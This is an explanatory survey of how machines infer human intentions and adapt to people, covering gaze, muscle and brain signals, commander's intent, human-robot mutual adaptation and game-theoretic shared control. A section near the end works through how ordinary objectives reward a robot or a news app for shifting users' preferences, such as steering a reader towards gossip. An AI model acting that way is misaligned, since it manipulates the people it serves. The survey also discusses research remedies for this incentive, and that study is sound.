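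The most serious problem is safety. An assistant could test whether a driver is keeping clear of a cyclist by pushing the car towards the cyclist, but no engineer should allow that. Pushing the car away is safer but reveals less, because a driver who wants at least a metre and a half of space may accept two metres without resisting. The test works best for quantities that a machine can change slightly in either direction without harm.

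### What the eyes, muscles and brain reveal in advance

Bodily signals can provide evidence of intention before a person has done anything that a machine could disturb. In *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration*, published in 2015, Huang and colleagues had "customers" ask a worker for sandwich ingredients. A program that used only the customers' gaze, recorded by a camera-based eye tracker, predicted the next ingredient with 76 per cent accuracy, about 1.8 seconds before they asked for it. People tend to look at what they want, but they also look at what they are comparing, checking or avoiding, as when a driver looks at a cyclist without intending to steer there.

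Electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes, often on the skin, to record the electrical activity that makes a muscle contract. This activity starts a fraction of a second before the limb moves, so it gives much less warning than gaze. EMG may be most useful to people who can hardly move. *An assistive robot that enables people with amyotrophia to perform sequences* describes a system that lets people with severe muscle wasting use these signals to control a robot arm in three dimensions. A joystick controls two directions at a time, but such an arm needs at least seven values for its position, angle and tool, so joystick users often have to switch between modes that each control only some of its movements.

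Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from the brain through electrodes on the scalp. In 2011, Haufe and colleagues compared EEG with muscle signals and pedal movement in *EEG potentials predict upcoming emergency brakings during simulated driving*. Emergency braking showed up first in the EEG, then in the muscle signals, then in the pedal movement. EEG and muscle signals were equally accurate. A simulated system that used both signals detected braking 130 milliseconds earlier than one that relied on the pedal. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 3.6 metres in that time.

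Predictions made further ahead of an action are often less reliable. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon and colleagues used a brain scanner to predict whether people would press a button with their left or right hand. Some brain regions carried information about the choice several seconds ahead, but the predictions were right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

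Even a small error rate matters when the act is rare. If a driver brakes hard once in ten hours, a detector that checks every second with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand will produce about 36 false alarms for each real emergency. That is acceptable if the system only primes the brakes, but not if it applies them.

### Readiness to move, and thoughts that are not plans

In the last second or so before a spontaneous movement, EEG often shows a slow change in voltage called the readiness potential. This change is not necessarily the start of an intention. *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft et al., 2016) tested whether people could still change their minds. Participants earned points by pressing a pedal while a light was green. A computer trained on their EEG tried to detect an approaching press and turned the light red as a signal not to press.

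People could cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement started. If the light came later, they began to move anyway, so a person may make a movement that they no longer intend. Because the readiness potential does not show a settled decision, a machine that acts on the early part of the signal should be able to undo what it does.

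There is also some doubt about what the readiness potential represents. Researchers usually find it by averaging the brain recordings made just before movements, which leaves out the times when the voltage rose and no movement followed. In 2012, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene showed that random fluctuations would produce a similar average if movement began when they crossed a threshold. If they are right, the early part of the rise reflects a state in which movement is more likely, and the person may not yet have decided to move.

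Inner speech is even further from action. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz et al., 2025) reports recordings from electrodes implanted in the brains of four people with paralysis. A computer decoded sentences they imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. It also decoded some of the numbers that participants apparently said to themselves while counting shapes, although nobody had asked them to imagine speaking.

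A device like this could therefore say something aloud that its user was only thinking. Kunz and colleagues found that imagined and attempted speech produce different brain activity, and a decoder can learn to tell them apart. They also tested an unlocking phrase that the user had to think of before decoding began, which the computer recognised more than 98 per cent of the time. Both methods check that the user means to speak, and so prevent a passing thought from becoming a command. They don't prove that the user stands by the sentence, since people say things they don't mean.

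Brain signals from a single moment can't show whether a person will stick to a plan. Repeated measurements are better evidence, and so is the person's response when something gets in the way.

### AI copilots for brain signals

A noisy brain signal may still be enough to choose between a few known options. Suppose each reading points to the right one of two targets 60 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. Each reading then changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. Once one target has eight more readings than the other, its probability is 96 per cent. Reaching that lead takes about 40 readings on average.

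An AI copilot can make a weak signal more useful by adding information about the task. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a copilot that Lee and colleagues developed for EEG. A neural network extracts patterns from the recording, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something through noisy measurements, estimates the movement the person intends. The system also adjusts its decoder as the person uses it. With the copilot, people without paralysis moved a cursor to targets 2.1 times as fast, and a paralysed participant did so 3.9 times as fast. That participant could not complete a task that involved picking up and placing objects with a robot arm unaided, but succeeded 93 per cent of the time with the copilot.

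These figures measure what the person and the copilot achieved together. The copilot could supply much of the movement, so the 93 per cent figure doesn't show how often EEG revealed the intention. The review lists work with unknown targets as future research, so a goal missing from the machine's list remains a problem here too.

Some systems take much more detailed input from the person. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025), a person with paralysis in all four limbs used a brain-computer interface to drive a real vehicle remotely. The person controlled speed and steering by moving a cursor, and a later version added a click for a full stop. Using both the cursor and the click, the person performed as well as a comparison group without paralysis when driving through a simulated town with traffic. Because the person chose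 the speed and direction throughout, the car's path was good evidence of what they wanted at each moment.

At the other extreme, *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface* (Meunier, Žák and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the user supplies only a high-level intention and an AI works out the details. The researchers hope this will help people whose cognitive impairments prevent them from using other interfaces. But the more the AI fills in, the less its output reveals about the user. A fluent reply to a friend may match the user's general intention without containing anything the user would have chosen to say.

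Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, let people choose between these extremes, with three levels of help ranging from assisted remote control to full automation. Their system combines EEG, muscle signals and eye tracking so that several people can work with several robots in a kitchen. An editorial, *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, concludes from this work that more automation can reduce the user's workload without reducing accuracy. Douglas and colleagues worry that highly automated systems leave people feeling less in control, which accuracy and workload don't measure.

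### Asking for the purpose of an order

Armed forces have long asked commanders to state their intentions, because commanders have to tell subordinates what they want without planning for every event. A US Army order includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions for success. Subordinates can then change the plan and still work towards the same end.

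*Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) reviews research on statements of intent to find out what a robot would need from them. Klein collected 97 such statements and found that they ranged from 21 to 484 words and often departed from the official guidance.

Shattuck tested whether statements of intent worked. Battalion commanders wrote orders that included a statement of intent, and company commanders used them to write their own orders. Both then received two reports of unexpected events. In one, the company could no longer carry out its specific mission, but the wider objective was still possible. In the other, the company finished early and had to decide what to do next. The company commanders said how they would respond, and the battalion commanders judged whether these responses matched their intent.

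They accepted 17 of 32 responses (53 per cent), and six of the accepted responses were poor matches. Commanders who had worked together for longer did no better. Some disagreed about what basic terms such as "delay" meant. These were trained officers who shared a profession and a language, so a robot that receives only the written statement is unlikely to do better without a lot of background knowledge.

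The content of the statement also matters. Winner and colleagues compared statements that prescribed courses of action with statements that gave priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. People given priorities agreed more about what the commander meant and adapted better. This makes sense, because a preference for low risk still helps people choose another route when the prescribed one is blocked. Priorities may also be easier for a machine to use, since a designer can turn them into weights in its calculations.

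### Ranking nine goals in a drone simulator

Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, developed a way to express such priorities for machines. The method separates what an operator wants to do, such as watch a building, from how they want to do it, which it represents as a ranked list of "quality goals". For drones, Schneider used nine goals, including keeping track of a target, being able to manoeuvre and staying in the area for a long time. The operator reorders the list as the situation changes.

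Seven experienced drone operators each flew three simulated missions and ranked the goals at set points, giving 131 rankings in about ten hours of flying. Schneider compared two rankings with a measure called divergence:

divergence = 2 × (sum of the differences in rank) / (n² − (n mod 2))

Here n is the number of goals, and n mod 2 is 1 if n is odd and 0 if it is even. With nine goals, the denominator is 80. Identical rankings have a divergence of 0. Swapping the first and last goals moves each by eight places, so the divergence is 2 × 16/80 = 0.4. Two random rankings have an average divergence of about 0.67.

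No operator ranked their priorities the same way twice in a mission, and the largest change within a mission was usually above 0.4. A machine that asked for priorities only before take-off would soon have outdated information. Operators in the same situation also disagreed with each other, and about half of the pairs differed by 0.4 or more. Agreement improved when Schneider removed the operators who differed most from the others, but this exaggerates how much the operators agreed, and the removed operators' priorities were not necessarily wrong.

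The measure probably exaggerates the disagreement. Schneider told operators to put irrelevant goals at the bottom in any order, but the formula counts every difference equally. If two operators agreed on five goals and ordered the other four at random, their divergence would still average 0.125.

Schneider then trained a program to estimate the rankings from flight and mission data, and tested it on five missions. Its median error was between 0.4 and 0.45, depending on the version. This is better than random, but another operator's ranking would be about as close. Estimates sometimes improved with time, and in one situation the error fell from 0.45 to 0.2 over five minutes. But the program missed some sudden changes. It did not respond when an operator lost contact with the aircraft, probably because its data did not include the state of the connection. It also missed the change in priorities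 after a generator failed, although its data included the failure.

The best version also used the operator's identity and their top-ranked goal. Schneider concludes that both help, but identity appears to have helped much more. On a combined score where lower is better, adding the top goal to the version with timing information improved the result only from 0.530 to 0.526. Adding the operator's identity lowered it to 0.418. The program had presumably learned the habits of people whose other missions were in its training data, which would not help with a new operator.

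Schneider measured only how closely the estimates matched the rankings. No autopilot acted on the estimates, so the study does not show whether a machine that had these priorities would be a better partner. Holder's evidence comes from human subordinates, so it does not show this either.

### Why an honest answer may be wrong

People don't always know exactly what they are controlling. In Marken's *Just Following Instructions* (2017), the user has to keep a disc at a constant size while a computer disturbs that size. When the six grey discs around it grow and shrink, the user unknowingly makes the main disc grow and shrink with them. In one set of results, control was nearly three times as accurate when the grey discs stayed the same size.

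The user would sincerely say that they were keeping the disc the same size, when they were actually keeping its size constant relative to the surrounding discs. An instructor might see poor performance even though the user was doing well at a slightly different task. Changing the surrounding discs reveals the difference, which asking again would not. Answers are even less reliable when a person expects to gain by misreporting, so an AI agent that asks a clarifying question has to allow for both sincere mistakes and deliberate misreporting.

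### Choosing between the methods

The results below come from different tasks, so the accuracy figures are not a ranking.

| | Disturbance | Bodily signals | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds for steering, months for slow habits | Can come before the act: 1.8 seconds for gaze, 0.13 for emergency braking | However long the person takes to answer |
| Accuracy | Good for one quick goal, poor for several or for goals beyond the person's skill | 76% for gaze in the sandwich task, about 60% for brain scans several seconds ahead | Company commanders matched the intent in 17 of 32 cases |
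| Burden | Extra corrections, and some risk | Equipment to wear, or surgery for implants | Interruptions, which cost most at busy moments |
| Privacy | Can reveal a goal without the person's knowledge | Can record health, attention and private thoughts | The person chooses what to disclose |

In an emergency, there is no time for a question and a deliberate disturbance would be dangerous. Bodily signals are the only one of the three methods that can help, and the machine should use them for actions that it can easily reverse. For a lasting preference, such as how much room a driver likes to leave, small natural disturbances such as gusts of wind over many journeys are probably better evidence than a glance or a hurried answer. Questions are best when the goal is abstract or far in the future, such as a program that colleagues can maintain, because a person's reactions to disturbances will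 not show why they want it.

Privacy depends on who runs the machine as well as on the method. A booking site could use a disturbance test to measure how much customers care about a price, by raising it a few dollars and watching who looks for the old one. The site could do this without electrodes or the customers' consent.

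## How people change in response to the machine

Every measurement of a person's habits or intentions describes someone working with a particular machine. The same person will usually act differently with a different machine. A model of that person that was accurate last month can therefore be wrong today, sometimes because the person has adapted to the machine that uses the model.

### Pilots who make up for the aircraft

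Some of the clearest evidence comes from pilots. McRuer and Krendel's *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974) describes tests in which a highly trained instructor pilot steered a simulated vehicle to follow a randomly moving target. The display showed only the error, the gap between the vehicle and the target, and the pilot tried to keep it at zero with a small stick. The vehicle's response to the stick changed between tests.

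| What the stick controlled | What the pilot's stick movements followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The error | 0.14 seconds |
| Speed, after a lag | The error and its rate of change | 0.16 seconds |
| Acceleration | The rate of change of the error | 0.43 seconds |
| Speed, in a vehicle that runs away if left alone | The error | 0.07 seconds |

When the stick controlled speed, the pilot acted as a simple gain, moving the stick in proportion to the error after a short delay. That doesn't work when the stick controls acceleration, because the vehicle keeps moving after the stick returns to the centre. The pilot then had to anticipate by responding to how fast the error was changing.

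These very different ways of steering both make the vehicle's speed follow the error. In the first case, the stick follows the error and the speed follows the stick. In the acceleration case, the stick follows the error's rate of change and the vehicle's acceleration follows the stick. Adding both up over time gives a speed that follows the error. A different person, who was not a pilot and had little training, steered a vehicle whose position followed the stick directly. This person's stick movements followed the running total of the error, so the speed again followed the error.

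McRuer and Krendel express this regularity as the crossover model:

Yp(jω) × Yc(jω) = ωc e^(−jωτ) / jω

Yp describes how the person responds to an error that varies at frequency ω, and Yc describes how the vehicle responds to the person. The letter j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing, and τ is the delay. The same rule in terms of time is

speed of the vehicle at time t = ωc × error at time t − τ

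An integrator is a system whose output accumulates its input, as a bath accumulates water from a tap. The person and the vehicle together therefore behave like an integrator with a delay. The vehicle follows the target closely when the target moves much more slowly than the crossover frequency, ωc, and the pilot's corrections hardly help when the target moves much faster. The formula describes this behaviour well only near ωc.

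The combined response of person and machine stays roughly constant because the person adapts to the machine. If an engineer makes a car respond twice as strongly to the steering wheel, the crossover model implies that an experienced driver will come to steer about half as strongly. A driver model fitted to the old car would then predict about twice as much steering as the driver applies.

Anticipation also has drawbacks. The loop is stable only while the delay, τ, multiplied by the correction speed per unit of error, ωc, is below π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of 0.14 seconds, ωc can go up to about 11 per second, so the pair could correct a 10-centimetre error at up to 112 centimetres per second. With a delay of 0.43 seconds, the limit is 37 centimetres per second. McRuer and Krendel report typical ωc measurements of 4.75 when the stick controlled speed and 3.25 when it controlled acceleration.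 They add that adapting to an awkward vehicle takes concentration and leaves the pilot less able to handle the unexpected. A machine can therefore look adequate in a test because the person is working hard to compensate for it.

These results come from well-trained, motivated people who gave the task their full attention, and from vehicles that did not change during the test. Many modern controllers, however, adjust themselves as they run. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) describes a simulated pilot that keeps adjusting its control decisions so that pilot and vehicle together follow the crossover model. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) extends this to a pilot who reacts after a delay while the controller is also adapting. This is much harder because the simulated pilot has to predict the future state of a system that is still changing.

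### The chance that a person follows the robot's lead

A pilot adjusts smoothly, but in many tasks people have to choose between a few distinct ways to act. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) gives the example of a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot's sensor faces forwards, so the job goes better if the robot faces the door. The person doesn't know this and may prefer to turn the table the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

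The bounded-memory model assumes that people respond only to the robot's recent actions. In the simplest version, they consider only the last step. If the robot's way of doing the task differs from theirs, they switch to the robot's way with probability α and keep their own with probability 1 − α. The person's adaptability, α, ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who switches at once.

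Suppose α is 0.3. The person has a 70 per cent chance of keeping their own way after one exposure to the robot's, 49 per cent after two and 34 per cent after three. So there is a 66 per cent chance that they have switched by then.

The robot starts without a value for α and has to estimate it from what the person does. Suppose it begins with equal probabilities for 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.5. The average falls to 0.25 after the person refuses to switch once, to 0.17 after a second refusal and to 0.12 after a third. The robot can therefore press for the better way at first and soon give in to someone who keeps refusing. In a simulation with a completely stubborn person, it gave in after two steps.

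The person and the robot can also both give way at the same moment and swap positions, a form of the mutual over-correction seen in tapping and steering. Learning that the robot yields to stubbornness gives a person a reason to hold out.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the bounded-memory model online with 69 people, who worked with a simulated robot through video clips. They compared it with cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preferences. People were more likely to adopt the robot's way when it used the bounded-memory model. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* reports p = 0.036 for this result, which means that if the two methods worked equally well, a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than 4 per cent of the time. People also found this robot more trustworthy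 than one that always did the task its own way.

Two follow-up experiments tested whether adaptability is a stable trait. In one, 58 people had to pass a robot in a corridor, and those who had refused to adapt in the table-carrying task were less likely to adapt here too. This supports the idea that a person's α is similar across tasks. In the other, 43 people carried the table repeatedly. The results did not support the researchers' prediction that stubborn people would trust the robot more as it kept giving way to them, and then become more willing to adapt.

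### Steering people away from their first choice

When a robot and a person move a table together, the robot makes no progress if it ignores a stubborn partner. A robot arm under joystick control, however, could ignore its user completely and still finish the job, because only the arm moves anything. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, therefore penalised the robot for each step on which its goal appeared to differ from the user's.

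They tested it with 51 people, who used a joystick to have a robot arm clear two bottles from a table. Each person first said which bottle they wanted the arm to take first. The researchers then set the other bottle as the better goal. Everyone did the task three times, with one of three robots.

The first robot always went for the other bottle. The second always helped with the bottle the person seemed to want, and 15 of its 17 users took their preferred bottle every time. The third used the bounded-memory model. By the last attempt, nine of its 16 users (56 per cent) were guiding the arm to the bottle they had not chosen, and 12 did so at least once. When the researchers asked those who had switched why they did so, only one gave a reason unrelated to the robot.

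People rated their trust in the bounded-memory robot at 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than trust in the robot that ignored them. Trust in the obedient robot was slightly higher still, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. With only 16 or 17 people in each group, a real loss of trust could easily have gone undetected.

The study shows that a robot can change people's choices while keeping most of their trust, but it is much weaker evidence that people benefit. The two bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and the second was better only because the researchers gave it 11 points and the first 10. The experiment imitates a case in which, say, one bottle is too heavy to lift first, but the method would work just as well if the points reflected a vendor's interests.

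### Training with partners that adapt

Engineers often train a cooperative machine with simulated partners because training with people is slow. If those partners never change, the machine can learn to fit in with each one without learning that its own behaviour affects what a partner does next. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* uses "co-adaptation" for teams in which both parties change at the same time. The term covers changes in expectations as well as behaviour.

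The obvious alternative is to train two adapting machines together, but such pairs tend to develop habits that other partners don't share. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *NestRL*, using a version of *Overcooked*, a video game about cooking. Two cooks who cannot talk have to settle on one of three salads, and each supplies one ingredient. Pairs that had trained together always succeeded, but cooks matched with partners from other training runs succeeded only 18.75 per cent of the time. Some of these new pairs failed even when both cooks had learned to make the same salad.

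NestRL trains machines in layers so that this can't happen:

1. The researchers write simple partners, each of which always makes one salad.
2. They train a second set of partners against these. Since the simple partners never change, the trained ones have to find out which salad is under way and adapt to it.
3. They freeze the second set and train the final agent against it. This agent always faces partners that respond to what it does.

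The second set learned to wait, committing to a salad after their partner in 85.5 per cent of games. Two cooks who both wait will never make a salad, so the final agent learned to go first, and did so in 79.6 per cent of games. When it led, its partner followed 84 per cent of the time. In a harder version, where some partners could make only some of the salads, the agent learned to pick up a single ingredient and hold it. A partner who could use that ingredient responded sooner, typically after 12 steps rather than 29, and the agent often switched if the response was slow. The agents learned all of these behaviours without being programmed to.

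Biswas and colleagues also applied the layered training to five existing designs. The table shows how often each succeeded with unfamiliar partners that adapted to it.

| Design | Trained with fixed partners | Trained with adapting partners |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL's own design | 63% | 82% |

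Every design improved, and three of the older ones then beat NestRL's design, although PACE did so by only one percentage point. The choice of training partners seems to matter more than the design, at least in this game.

The researchers then had 25 people play with NestRL and with PACE. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of games with NestRL and 52 per cent with PACE. They improved over the five games of a round only with NestRL. People felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it as more adaptive.

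This may not happen with every partner. Biswas and colleagues cite a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with all possible adapting partners, and people may adapt in ways that the simulated partners did not. More importantly, everyone in this game has the same goal, and one salad is as good as another. Going first helps when the person has no preference. If the person wanted the potato salad, an agent that had learned to commit early and wait for others to follow would often impose its own choice. Biswas and colleagues leave partly conflicting goals to future work.

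### Learning when to rely on advice

When a machine only gives advice, people adapt mainly by changing how often they follow its advice. Relying on the machine too much or too little can cancel the benefit of good advice.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Adding the AI improved results when people were the better of the two, but adding people made results worse when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is bad.

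Their search ended in June 2023, before most of today's systems existed, but a later trial fits the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, prompted by the researchers, scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 apparently made little use of the better answers available to them.

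Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, offer an explanation of why people ignore good advice. In their model, people follow their own judgement whenever they feel confident. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with probability

r = 1 − d

where d is how often the AI contradicts them on cases they feel confident about. People judge the adviser on the questions they think they can answer, and apply the verdict to the questions they can't.

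Suppose that when a person is unsure, they are right half the time alone and the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. If the AI contradicts the person on 30 per cent of the cases where they are confident, the person follows it on 70 per cent of the unsure cases and gets 78 per cent of all the unsure cases right (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). Training the AI to agree more would make the person follow it more often, but the AI might also learn to copy the person's errors. If its accuracy on the unsure cases fell to 60 per cent, the person would get only 60 per cent of them right, even by following it every time.

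Amin and colleagues therefore propose two models behind one interface. One is trained to match people's answers where they are confident, and the other to be right where they are not. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident. They tested this on pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which they often confuse. People alone were right 65.1 per cent of the time.

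| Kind of AI | AI alone | Person with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to correct | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the pair's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switches between agreeing and correcting | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Switching gave the best result for the pair, 4.2 points above the best single model. But the pair still did 7.5 points worse than the switching AI alone, the same shortfall Vaccaro and her colleagues found.

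The right-hand column also comes from a simulation. The researchers built simulated people from real people's answers and confidence, and had them rely on the AI exactly as the formula predicts. The test shows what would happen if the formula were right, but real people may behave differently. Under the formula, for instance, a confident person never listens, so nothing is lost when the AI agrees with their mistake. In practice, a doctor who is sure of the wrong diagnosis might change their mind if the AI disagreed, and an AI that switched to agreement would remove that chance. People might also learn that the AI's agreement means very little if they notice that it nearly always agrees when they feel sure.

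### When changing the person is the easy way

So far, people have changed what they do, or whose advice they take, more than what they ultimately want. A machine that can change what people want raises a harder problem, because it could satisfy them by making them want things that are easy to provide.

The robot arm shows how this follows from an ordinary objective. Nikolaidis and colleagues gave the robot 11 points for reaching its own preferred bottle, 10 for the user's, and a penalty of 0.32 for every step of disagreement. Leave aside the distances to the bottles and suppose that α is known. Each step on which the robot pulls towards its own bottle costs 0.32 points and has a probability α of winning the user over, which gains 1 point. Pulling pays whenever

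α × 1 > 0.32

So the robot should defer to a user with α = 0.3 and keep pulling against a user with α = 0.4. The penalty stops as soon as the two agree, whether the robot adopts the user's goal or the user adopts the robot's. The penalty, which the designers included to protect the user's preference, therefore also rewards the robot for changing that preference if the user is adaptable enough.

For the bottles, this may be harmless or even helpful, because the user probably wants a clear table and the order of the bottles is a means to that. If one bottle is too heavy, the robot could let users decide for themselves by displaying this fact instead of pulling on the arm.

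A news app could affect something deeper. Suppose a reader wants in-depth reporting, and the app earns 6 points a week for satisfying her with it. Gossip would satisfy her only enough for 3 points. But gossip is cheap and plentiful, so a reader who wanted it would be worth 9 points a week. Suppose also that one week of gossip has a 50 per cent chance of changing her taste for good, and that the app goes back to in-depth reporting if it fails. Over T weeks, the two policies earn on average

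- 6T points for giving her what she wants
- 3 + 7.5 × (T − 1) points for trying to change her

The two have equal totals at three weeks. Over ten weeks, the first earns 60 points and the second 70.5. The app will manipulate her without being instructed to if it maximises her satisfaction over a long enough period, with each week's satisfaction judged by her taste that week.

Researchers have proposed several ways to remove this incentive, and each changes a different part of the calculation. The simplest is to have the machine plan only a short way ahead. Over two weeks, the attempt earns 10.5 points, compared with 12 for not making it, so the machine has no reason to try. But such a machine is also a poor choice for anything that takes months, like teaching.

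Another option is to keep judging the results by the reader's original taste. A week of gossip then loses 3 points and gains nothing later. But the app would also keep using her original taste if she changed her mind for her own reasons, as people do when they grow up or take up a new interest.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) suggests leaving the machine's influence on people's wants out of what it optimises. The app would plan as though nothing it showed could alter the reader's taste, but would still adapt if her taste changed. The obedient robot in the bottle experiment worked similarly, since the researchers had fixed its estimate of α at zero and valued both bottles equally. This approach removes the incentive to change people, but it doesn't prevent accidental changes, such as an app making its readers angrier.

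*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) addresses accidental changes more directly. It describes a way to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users' preferences, and to penalise changes outside a range considered safe. One possible benchmark is how preferences would have developed without the recommender. This is difficult to estimate for people who have used one every day for years, and somebody still has to decide which changes are safe.

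In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight formal definitions of what a machine should aim for when people's wants can change. Each definition either allowed influence that people would not want or made the machine too cautious to be of much use.

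## Sharing control when the two want different outcomes

When neither party gives up its goal, both may pull on the same object. Suppose a person and a robot are sliding a load along a rail. The person pulls it towards the 1.0-metre mark and the robot towards the 0.5-metre mark. Each pulls like a spring, with 100 newtons of force for every metre between the load and that party's target.

The load comes to rest at 0.75 metres, which is neither the person's target nor the robot's. The person is pulling one way with 25 newtons, about the weight of two and a half litres of water, and the robot is pulling the other way just as hard. Both have to keep pulling to hold the load there.

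If the person pulls three times as stiffly, the load moves to 0.875 metres, but each party now pulls with 37.5 newtons. If the robot then also pulls three times as stiffly, the load returns to 0.75 metres and each pulls with 75 newtons, which the motor can sustain for longer than the person can.

### From a tug of war to an agreed target

Franceschi, Beschi and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory*, treat this situation as a differential game, a game in which the parties act continuously and equations of motion determine what happens next. Each party has a cost that it tries to keep low. In a simplified form, the person's cost for each second is

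(distance from the person's target)² + r × (person's force)²

The robot's cost function has the same form, but uses the robot's target and force. The number r sets how much effort counts compared with distance.

Franceschi and colleagues compare three ways to choose the forces. Under independent control, each party minimises its own cost function and treats the other's force as an outside disturbance, like wind. For a load that stays wherever it is left, each party then pulls like a spring with stiffness 1/√r. With r = 0.0001, the stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, so the two springs are an example of independent control. If the robot's weight on effort, r, is reduced to a quarter, its stiffness doubles. The load then rests at 0.67 metres with each party pulling 33 newtons, so the person pulls harder and gets a worse result.

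The second method looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which each party takes the other's strategy into account. *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* defines this as a steady state in which neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. The two keep pulling against each other in this method too, because a party that stopped would get a worse outcome.

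The third method is cooperative. Both parties minimise a single combined cost:

α × person's cost + (1 − α) × robot's cost

Here α is the weight on the person's cost, a number between 0 and 1, and has nothing to do with the adaptability that the same letter stood for earlier. If both costs count distance equally, the combined cost gives the two parties one agreed target:

agreed target = α × 1.0 + (1 − α) × 0.5

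Both parties now pull towards this point, so their effort falls to zero once the load is there. The weight also determines how they divide the work while moving it. If r is the same for both, the person supplies a share 1 − α of the force, because a higher α penalises the person's effort more heavily in the combined cost.

| α | Agreed target | Person's share of the force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 m | 80% |
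| 0.5 | 0.75 m | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 m | 10% |

At α = 0.2, the person does most of the work of moving the load to a place near the robot's target. Franceschi and colleagues doubt that people would accept this. In their simulations, cooperation lowered the person's cost only when α was above about 0.6. They suggest using the cooperative method when the person leads, and one of the other two when the robot has to lead.

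Cooperation also removes the advantage the robot has from being tireless. When the researchers reduced the penalty on the robot's effort, the load's resting place moved under the first two methods. Under cooperation, only the division of work changed, and the resting place depended on the designer's choice of α.

Franceschi and colleagues then tried the three methods on a UR5, an industrial robot arm, with a target of 0.6 metres for the person and 0.3 metres for the robot. With α = 0.5, the forces from the person and the robot died away under the cooperative method once the arm reached the agreed target. Under the other two methods, both kept pulling, and the arm oscillated because the person did not behave exactly as the model predicted. The person's measured forces also matched the cooperative model better than the other two models.

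The test conditions were favourable because the operator was trained, understood the control methods and knew the value of α, and the researchers gave the robot the person's target. The test shows that the method can work for someone who has already agreed to cooperate, but others may behave differently. Franceschi and colleagues describe an experiment by Na and Cole in which six drivers shared the steering with a system that turned the front wheels itself. Three drivers steered more like players in a non-cooperative game than like drivers who ignored the system's strategy. But Na and Cole had programmed the system to play non-cooperatively, which gave the drivers little reason to do anything else.

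### Estimating how strongly the person corrects

A robot also needs an estimate of how the person will respond to an error. In *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction* (Li, Carboni and colleagues, 2019), the robot makes this estimate while the two are moving together. It predicts the next movement and uses the difference between the prediction and what happens to revise its model of the person's control law, the rule that turns errors into forces. It then adjusts its own control law to suit.

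Li and colleagues tested this with people who held a handle on the robot and reached for a target. Drnach and Ting (2019) explain in *Ask this robot for a helping hand* that the robot increased its help when the person was too weak to finish the movement. As the person improved, the robot began to work against them. A patient who only wanted to reach the target might not want this resistance, but it could be useful in physical therapy because patients who get too much help tend to slack off.

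The researchers had fixed the target in advance, so the robot only had to estimate how strongly the person corrected errors. Estimating the target as well is harder. At 0.75 metres, a pull of 25 newtons could come from someone with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and a target of 1.0 metre, or from someone half as stiff with a target of 1.25 metres. If the load moves to 0.80 metres, the first person will pull with 20 newtons and the second with 22.5. The robot can calculate the stiffness from this change in force, and then the target, as long as neither has changed in the meantime.

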